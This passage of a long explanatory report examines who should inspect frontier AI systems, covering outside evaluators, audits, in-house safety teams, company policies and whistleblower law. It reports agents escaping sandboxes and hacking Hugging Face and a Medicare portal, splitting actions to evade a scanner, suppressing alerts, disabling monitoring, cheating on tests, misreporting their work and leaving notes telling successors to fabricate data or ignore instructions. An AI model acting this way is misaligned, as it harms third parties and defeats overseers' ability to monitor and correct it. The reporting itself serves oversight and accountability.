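# Independent AI certification and in-house AI safety teams: who should inspect AI systems, and with what access

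## What is an inspection of an AI system, and who carries it out?

An inspection of an AI system is an organised attempt to find out what the system can do, how it behaves, or whether the company that built it (the developer) follows the safety practices it claims to follow. The inspector may work for the developer, one of its customers, a government, or an outside body that neither sells nor buys the system. Most of the current dispute concerns frontier AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build such models and have a large say in when outsiders may inspect them, what those outsiders may examine, and how much of the results becomes public.

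### From training to release

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer's computers adjust over weeks or months of training. Engineers save copies along the way, called checkpoints. An inspector who can run several checkpoints can see when a capability or an unwanted behavior appeared. In its answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, OpenAI wrote that outside assessors received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch.

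Then the developer's own staff start to use the model for writing code, running experiments and testing its abilities. The model can already do harm at this stage, before any customer has used it. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company might keep a dangerous system for internal use only, in which case an inspector who waits for the public product will never see it. OpenAI's Astra model caused trouble at this stage. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra because the model was far better at cybersecurity tasks than the company's controls allowed for, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026); the worry was that it might find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself. OpenAI delayed the wider release. It also tightened the rules for testing the model, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development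 of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, a sensible step because a model that can break into computers is dangerous to test.

Outside evaluators often get access only when a model is nearly finished. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its public release but got four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation bodies have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Late testing is also a bad time to discover problems, because training is over, staff have been using the model for some time, and anything that needs more than a small repair could delay the launch.

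After release, developers keep changing the model and the software around it, and users find new things to do with both, so an inspection's accurate conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to combine periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes its safety decisions, with extra reviews after a major release or a serious incident and automatic monitoring of whatever changes daily.

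### Evaluation, audit, certification, investigation

People use these words loosely, and a company that has passed one kind of inspection can easily sound as if it has passed another. The simplest way to tell the kinds of inspection apart is by the question the inspector sets out to answer.

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do and how it behaves. The evaluator typically gives the model questions or scenarios and analyses its responses. Some evaluators look for dangerous skills, in hacking or biology for instance, and others for unwanted behaviour, such as lying or taking on tasks that nobody assigned. The results are measured under stated conditions and may not apply under others. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR that it is hard to make such results meaningful outside the test settings.

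An auditor checks whether the company's statements about safety are true and whether its practices meet the relevant standard, which requires evidence that the company does not publish. The auditor has to find out, for example, whether the tests in the published report took place as described, who can copy the weights, and whether a product manager can overrule the safety staff. Testing one model, however thoroughly, cannot answer these questions. Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to examine one part and draw a conclusion about the whole company.

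Certification reduces the findings of an inspection to a formal statement that a system or a company meets a named standard. It is meant for buyers who will never read a technical report. In *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, gives the example of a vacuum cleaner. Independent laboratories have tested its battery, so the customer need not think about fire. But unlike a battery of a given design, an AI system may change from one month to the next. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose certificates that lapse automatically when the conditions they were based on change.

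An incident investigation tries to establish what went wrong, why, and whether the failure was isolated or a sign of a wider problem. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the research nonprofit METR proposes that investigators read transcripts of what the model did, interview employees, and study the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour. All of these steps require more access than the public product provides.

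Inspections also differ in who carries them out. In a first-party inspection, the developer checks its own work. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, in the company's words, it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety. A company's own inspection can therefore stop a product, though in this case the company also set the standard the model had to meet.

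A second-party inspection comes from someone with a stake in the product as a user or buyer, such as a bank that tests a model before giving it access to customer accounts. In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, urged similar caution on everyone who deploys advanced AI, saying they should assume that a model is compromised, contain it, and not simply accept its maker's assurances, according to The Straits Times' *Microsoft CEO Nadella calls for ‘emergency brake’ on advanced AI*. Insurers have a similar interest because they would have to pay for failures, and Brundage told Kahn that they may come to demand audits before they write policies.

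A third-party inspection is done by a body that belongs to neither side. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave it the final model, a "railfree" version (presumably without the usual guardrails, given the name), the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers), and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR chose its own methods, but it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. An inspector can therefore be a third party and still be limited by its contract in what it can say publicly.

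### The inspectors

The field is small. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. These are the ones that matter most for what follows:

- In-house safety teams are the developer's own staff. They test models from training onwards, watch for breaches of the company's rules and advise on release.
- METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how far models can act on their own and investigates incidents. It has assessed models since GPT-4 and an early Claude in March 2023. It takes no payment for this, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though developers supply access and free use of their models.
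- Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, and asks whether the developer's safeguards would notice.
- Transluce is a research nonprofit that studies AI systems and how to evaluate them. Its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the industry group behind AEF-1.
- Faculty, a British AI firm with about 400 staff, is a commercial inspector. The consultancy Accenture agreed to buy it in January 2026, as Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported, and it now leads Accenture's evaluations at Anthropic.
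- The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models before release, with the developers' cooperation.

Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that the two government institutes found and developers then fixed before launch. But this cooperation can stop. According to a news item in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic left the British institute out of the testing of its Mythos 5.1 model, the first time it had done so for one of its models.

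The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage co-founded, is often grouped with auditors, but it works on standards and policy for audits and is not itself an auditor. Brundage told Kahn that it is a think tank and doesn't want "all the Fortune 500 companies as customers". It does plan some pilot audits with companies to show that such audits can be done.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

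In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) escaped from their test environments. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the real systems of outside organisations from test environments that were supposed to be sealed. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing part in building its own successors as his two reasons for slowing the development of AI. He also committed Anthropic to taking in embedded evaluators, who are outside inspectors working within the company on a continuing basis. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would do this too. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary White House Accord that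 included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". No leading developer had adopted the practice before these commitments, but within about three weeks most had promised it in some form.

According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei pledged to give evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk staff. They could talk to employees directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control; Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The arrangement is modelled on bank supervision, where officials sometimes work alongside the bank's employees. Altman promised independent evaluators with employee-level access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race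 They Started*, but didn't specify the other terms. Infobae also noted that Anthropic had agreed to let others watch, while any actual slowing still depended on its competitors and on governments. The contracts with Accenture, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and others came later that autumn.

### Who should have the job?

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, puts the responsibility on each company. ITPro reported that he told a conference in September that a firm should not release a product if it is not confident the product is safe. His view has some merit, because the developer has the weights, the records and the people who know where to look. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is an example of what he describes. He also does not seem to reject outside assessors altogether, since Nvidia signed the Accord. But his rule suits products that are harmless until release,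 and that summer's agents did their damage in tests, when nobody was deciding whether to release them.

Brundage and Amodei want outsiders to verify what the companies claim. Brundage and colleagues argue that asking companies to publish more will not be enough, because much of the relevant detail is confidential, often for good reason, and takes an expert to interpret. The developer's own staff can read it, but their employer is also racing to release products, and safety teams come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. The remaining option is an outsider who may see the private material and report a conclusion, much as a financial auditor does. An auditor who visits several companies can also compare them. Brundage and colleagues add that, without audits, careful developers spend more on caution while careless ones make the same claims without that expense. Amodei makes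 the narrower, more practical case that competitors will not keep to an agreed pace unless somebody can check that the others are keeping to it. Embedded evaluators could do so "at the level of nuts and bolts", as The Indian Express quotes him in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Nadella welcomed embedded evaluators a day after Amodei's essay, but with a condition. Governance "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities", he wrote, and needs broad representation from different countries and fields, including academia, according to News' *Microsoft chief backs pacing AI, independent evaluators for superintelligence* (2026). He was probably not talking only about inspectors. NDTV's *'Not Worth Pursuing If...': Satya Nadella Joins AI Slowdown Debate* interpreted the remark as being about who controls AI in general, and Microsoft, which uses other companies' models as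 well as building its own, has a commercial reason to dislike depending on a few suppliers. But the concern also applies to inspectors, because so few bodies are qualified that different companies use the same ones. METR has already agreed to work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so both companies may share any blind spot it has.

Others want government to license the inspectors or do the inspecting itself. Fathom campaigns for laws to create independent verification organisations, officially recognised outside bodies that would check AI companies against safety criteria, and US legislators have put forward several related bills. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that companies can almost dictate terms to evaluators at present, and that this would change only if the law required evaluations and set how extensive they must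 be. Amodei also partly favours a government role. His June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The Decoder reported that he wanted a government agency, similar to the US regulator that clears aircraft to fly, with the power to block or withdraw a model.

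Brundage disagrees with him here. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that government approval before deployment will "rarely if ever be the right approach for AI". In their paper, he and his colleagues prefer private auditors overseen by a public body, because they doubt that governments alone have the expertise or the speed. For now, the US government has chosen neither approach. President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and signalled that he would let them continue it, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), though in October his new AI task force warned developers that they must disclose incidents immediately.

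## What can an in-house safety team find, and what can stop it from acting?

As long as AI companies regulate themselves, their own staff do most of the checking. Staff can see far more than outside inspectors can, but managers who also have a product to launch decide what to do about the findings. In 2026 one developer cancelled a release because of its staff's tests, but also took four weeks to tell a government about a break-in that its staff had already recorded.

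### What insiders can see

In-house staff are present all the time, including the months when colleagues use a model before customers do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how this helped with a model built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models gave up when they hit a technical restriction, but this one kept trying. In one exercise, it was told to post its results only to the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox (the sealed environment meant to contain it) and posted them on a public website. In another, it got past a security scanner by breaking a blocked action into steps that each looked harmless. OpenAI discovered this kind of behaviour only through limited, monitored use inside the company, after its standard tests had missed it.

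OpenAI suspended access to the model, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that looks at a whole session instead of one action at a time. Then staff replayed some of the old situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. (Nobody outside the company checked that judgement before access resumed, as far as OpenAI's account goes.)

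Insiders also have the full logs, which matter because some misbehaviour never reaches the user's screen. A long task can produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the software periodically condenses the work so far into a summary, and a fresh copy of the model continues from there. Origo's *A mesterséges intelligencia rejtélyes üzeneteket hagyott az utódainak* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers found summaries in which a model told the next copy what to hide. One model couldn't find the data for a financial table, so it advised the next copy to make up plausible numbers and mention the problem only if the user asked. Another said not to mention mismatched labels in a supplier database.

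Garfinkle (2026) reports that these notes appeared "many" times in the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, in *‘Be transparent only if asked’*, whose title is one of the model's own instructions. The "successor" was another copy continuing the same task, not a later product. During the training of Astra, the next model, one summary urged the following copy to ignore its developer's instructions, and another tried to pass on a personality that answered to neither companies nor governments. The successors seem to have ignored both, but in another case the next copy obeyed. An automatic monitor alerted the researchers, who built a way to recognise such notes and searched the training data. They found 27 summaries, apparently all from Astra's training, that encouraged a successor to get around its rules. OpenAI says it has since fixed the problem.

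An outsider with access only to the finished model would probably have found none of this. But it also helped that the notes were in plain language and the monitor was working. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reported that METR, after its own evaluation of the model, praised OpenAI for catching the cheating through internal monitoring. METR took some comfort from how obvious the bad behaviour was, but added that a future model with a much cleaner record could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

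Third, insiders know how the model was made, including what changed between two versions, and can test whether a change in training caused a change in behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, lists an attempt to forecast misbehaviour by simulating staff traffic on Codex, the company's coding tool. An outside evaluator can write realistic scenarios but doesn't have real ones from thousands of colleagues.

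Finally, insiders can stop a run themselves, whereas an outside evaluator would have to persuade someone else to do it. When an agent slipped through a gap in the network restrictions during training in September, OpenAI halted the affected run and suspended similar work on its most capable systems, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI also installed monitoring software meant to flag odd behaviour within 15 minutes, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Alerts that fast would let staff end a run on the day it goes wrong.

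### The launch that OpenAI cancelled

GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent example of in-house testing that changed a decision. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The launch had been due in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks that users had authorised, without checking with them.

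OpenAI's new model was less prone to what the company calls laziness, or stopping before the work is finished. But Digital Trends reported that it would continue without asking permission and sometimes use outside tools even when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described "a trade-off". The two changes may well have a common cause, since a model that learns to push through obstacles can come to treat a user's limits as another obstacle. OpenAI planned to investigate, and it is much better placed to do so than an outsider who can only observe that one version behaves worse than another.

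The decision came at a bad time for OpenAI, just before its annual developer conference and on the day that Anthropic launched a competing model. But it was easier than some, because customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be cautious. The setback was limited too, as OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). A safety team would face a harder test if it found a problem that customers would never notice and that would take a year to fix.

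### Why a finding may go nowhere

Testers miss some problems because they share assumptions with the people who built the model. OpenAI's older tests relied on the assumption that a model would stop when it met a barrier, so they missed one that kept going. In its account of that episode, dated 20 July, the company said staff had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since they restored access. That may have been true of that model, but the next day OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face from a security test.

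Deadlines narrow the search further. A tester who suspects a flaw two days before launch can run a quick check or ask for a delay, which means explaining to several hundred colleagues why their work has to wait. AI companies add to the pressure by paying their staff partly in shares. Mint reported that in November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut. A researcher who found a serious flaw that week might reduce the value of her own savings by reporting it. Because tests that nobody ran leave no record, it's hard to say how much these pressures change what people find.

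Managers can also listen to a safety team and overrule it, even when the team is right. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership may accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

### The Medicare portal

In June an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to parliament.

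- **18 June** (early on 19 June in Australia). An internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.
- **12 August.** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".
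- **10 September.** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public.
- **11 September.** The agency's staff opened the email in their daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September.** They confirmed the flaw and took the portal offline.
- **19 September.** The prime minister's office learned of the breach.

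OpenAI therefore took 55 days to find the intrusion and another 29 to report it. The first delay was a failure of monitoring, although only an insider could have searched the records and found the case at all. The second delay occurred because no process led to a prompt warning, even though the security team knew what had happened. OpenAI said it had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete and should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that summarises the company's statement. While OpenAI investigated, the agency's portal stayed online with a flaw that OpenAI knew about and the agency didn't.

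Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that Sam Altman had admitted OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch here", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The government's own systems had failed to notice the intrusion, and Albanese said the investigation would ask why, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

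On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published a new framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases, including the notes that GPT-5.6 Sol left. The Medicare breach was not among them. Tom's Hardware suggests this is because cases that affect third parties go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track". Security is a good reason to withhold details from the public until the victim has closed the hole, but not to withhold them from the victim. According to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI officials also knew for weeks about an earlier episode in Germany, which the company calls the "wiki incident", and discussed it publicly only after a Reuters story. OpenAI then said that its disclosure practices needed to expand. The new framework is voluntary, and Origo notes that it doesn't require independent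 experts to examine every case.

### When the company changes the rule

An in-house team applies its employer's rules, and the employer can rewrite them. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause training more powerful models if adequate safeguards weren't ready. Version 3 of the policy, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

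Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its rivals continued. In the new policy, Anthropic makes the same argument that if careful developers pause and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic also said that governments had not introduced the common rules it had hoped for, and that it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish safety roadmaps and regular reports on the risks of its models.

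The argument has some merit. A pause by one company might achieve little, and a promise that a company would break under pressure is worth less than a modest one it keeps. But the change matters a great deal for the safety team. A finding that safeguards were inadequate was supposed to stop the work under the old policy, whereas leadership now weighs it against the position of competitors, which safety researchers have no special knowledge of and no say over. Anthropic was entitled to make the change, and it could do so by itself because nobody outside the company had the power to hold it to the original text.

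### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without the safeguards or monitoring needed to protect the public. He said the Hugging Face attack was "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). In the same statement he called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026).

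IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks, but it does mean that OpenAI's staff were finding the incidents, even if they failed to prevent them. Other developers may draw the awkward lesson that keeping careful records of their failures gives them more to hand over when somebody investigates.

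According to Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. If so, an in-house team's access to full logs is less useful than it appears, because the model can interfere with the system staff use to decide where to look.

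OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be picking on OpenAI for a problem that all the major developers have found, Broadband Breakfast reported. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to deal with it, publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. No court has ruled on the state's allegations. The charge about culture will be particularly hard to prove from a list of incidents, since a careful company with powerful models might have a long list too. Internal messages would be better evidence if they showed that staff had warned about the test environment and managers had gone ahead anyway.

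The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, that would come to $200,000, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size. The state is also asking for an order to change OpenAI's practices and for the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and these demands matter much more.

### Three lines and a board

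Banks and other large companies have an established way of dividing this work, which the Institute of Internal Auditors calls the Three Lines Model. The first line is the operating teams, who make the product and are responsible for the risks they create. The second is risk and compliance staff, who set limits and advise and challenge the first line, but answer to management. The third is internal auditors, who are also employees but run no operations, and who report to the board on whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

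Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied the three-lines model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022). The teams that train an AI model would be the first line, and much of what people call a safety team would be the second. In practice, safety researchers often do both jobs, testing the model and then helping to repair it. This makes them effective, but it leaves only the managers they share with everyone else to check their work.

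In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues for adding the missing third line. He writes that dangerous capabilities can emerge unnoticed, that risks are hard to assess, and that developers don't seem to follow best practice in governing them. A board that hears about safety only from the chief executive can't easily tell when the chief executive is wrong. An internal auditor might not have caught the Medicare intrusion, but could have sampled past incidents, measured how long the company took to warn the victims, and told the board before June that there was no working deadline for doing so.

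Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on people who can recognise bad practice, which is hard in a field where good practice changes every few months. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) discusses practical choices such as what the auditors should cover beyond tests of individual models, how much technical information they may see, how often they should report, and who should employ them. A company's own employees are less likely to leak secrets, but auditors from an outside firm have less to fear from the chief executive.

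Few developers can be shown to have an internal audit function for AI safety. Alphabet and Microsoft, as large listed companies, have internal auditors who report to a board committee, but it is unclear how far they examine the safety of frontier models. According to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI has described an enterprise risk framework that rates risks by likelihood and impact and sorts them into acceptable, needing mitigation, and unacceptable. This is second-line risk management rather than internal audit. Going public may change this a little, because the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but the rule doesn't require the auditors to understand how a model behaves.

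### What happened at Boeing

Aviation has gone further than any of these proposals by giving company employees the regulator's authority. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees belonged to a unit that could approve designs and tests on the FAA's behalf, supervised by a few dozen FAA staff. The FAA used to appoint such employees itself, and they reported to it, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed them.

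Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, flight-control software known as MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that one of Boeing's authorised engineers had asked in 2015 whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but Boeing kept the design. The committee also found that several authorised employees knew that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software. Boeing itself considered such a delay potentially catastrophic, but none of these employees told the FAA.

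Boeing had surveyed these employees in 2016. Of those who answered, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The aircraft was competing with a new Airbus model, and Boeing's managers were determined to keep to the schedule. The regulator couldn't be relied on to correct this either. The committee described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts.

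Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee whom a manufacturer appoints to such a unit and provide advisers they can turn to, and managers who interfere with their work face civil penalties. Boeing also reorganised its unit to put more distance between its members and the managers of the aircraft programmes. In February 2024, an expert panel requested by Congress reported that the new structure was better, but that Boeing could still retaliate against these employees through their salaries and their ranking for layoffs. An AI company's safety researcher has a weaker position than Boeing's engineers had even before the reforms, because no regulator has delegated any authority to her and she has no formal duty to one.

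## What protects an employee who reports a breach?

An employee who finds a breach can report it to her manager, an internal hotline, the board, a regulator, an outside evaluator or a journalist. Her legal protection depends heavily on which she chooses. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, protects many reports to managers and governments, but its AI law doesn't list outside evaluators among the people she may safely tell. That omission mattered in October 2026, when two safety researchers said OpenAI had fired them over how they talked to evaluators.

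### Telling a manager

Most findings go to a manager first, and the manager may do nothing. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the newest models were not properly monitored during testing, according to a New York Times report quoted by Marcus (2026) in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could ship on time, and the employees say no new safeguards followed. Whistleblower laws would not have helped, because they forbid retaliation but don't oblige a manager to act on a warning.

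If the manager does retaliate, the main AI-specific protection is in SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers. The text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, protects a "covered employee" who reports a problem to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct it. The law protects her even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable cause to believe that the developer had broken SB 53's safety rules or that its activities posed a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk.

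But the threshold for a catastrophic risk is high. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025) defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage. If an OpenAI employee had complained in August that nobody had warned Australia about the Medicare break-in, she would have needed to show a breach of SB 53 itself, because the intrusion was far below that threshold. California's general whistleblower statute might have protected her better, since it covers employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of any state or federal law.

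An employee's protection also depends on her job. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a violation of SB 53, but only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. It's unclear exactly who belongs to this group. A tester on a safety team probably does, but an engineer who happens to find the same danger while speeding up training may not. Contractors have even less protection because legislators removed them from the bill's whistleblower provisions, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

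### The hotline and the board

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and give its officers and directors a summary at least quarterly, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). If an employee accuses an officer or director, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person, as Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes. This gives the board a source of information that doesn't depend on the chief executive's goodwill. But anonymity is fragile in a small team, because a manager can guess who reported a log if only four people have seen it.

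An employee who goes to the board in person takes a larger risk. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. According to the blogger Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Aschenbrenner says the company used a pretext to punish him for taking security concerns to the board. SB 53 would probably give someone in his position a better claim today, if the security hole was serious enough for the law to cover.

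A company can still dismiss an employee who has made a protected report if she does bad work or breaks an unrelated rule. If she sues under SB 53, she must first show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees, but by then she may have been out of work for years.

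### Going to a government

SB 53 also protects covered employees who report to California's attorney general or to a federal authority, and it forbids contracts that would prevent such reports. In 2024, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that OpenAI's severance and confidentiality agreements were illegally restrictive, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). Federal trade secret law also gives immunity to anyone who discloses a secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime or other violation. An employee can therefore show a regulator confidential material that she could not safely show a friend at another lab.

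The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would extend protection nationwide, but it isn't law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025, and it was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill covers employees who report AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and double their lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The bill doesn't list outside evaluators among the recipients of protected reports. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, point out that it could also fail to protect evaluators contracted to test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI laws. SB 53 is one of those state laws.

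The European Union protects more people. Its 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, since 2 August 2026. It covers current and former workers, job applicants, contractors and the staff of suppliers, so it could protect an evaluator's employee who discovers a breach at a developer. A whistleblower can use the company's internal channel or go straight to a public authority, including the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. If the company then punishes her, it has to prove it had another reason. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law, so it may not protect an employee who reports that a lawful model is dangerous. It also works through the national laws of member states, so a researcher in San Francisco probably can't rely on it.

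Employees in Europe are not automatically protected either when they report a breach to an independent evaluator. But the directive allows companies to appoint an outside party to run their internal reporting channel. If a developer appointed an evaluator to run its channel, its European staff would have a protected way to report a breach to that evaluator.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let METR carry out a limited investigation and made Tomek Korbak, one of its safety researchers, the main technical contact. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, to help read the logs. Korbak says he talked to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and also on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report syndicated in Hindustan Times, Korbak argued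 internally that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property.

Korbak's colleague Mikita Balesni was trying to preserve the chain of thought, which OpenAI had used to investigate the attack. He and others wrote a proposal for companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. It resembled an earlier draft by Greenblatt. Balesni says he discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt.

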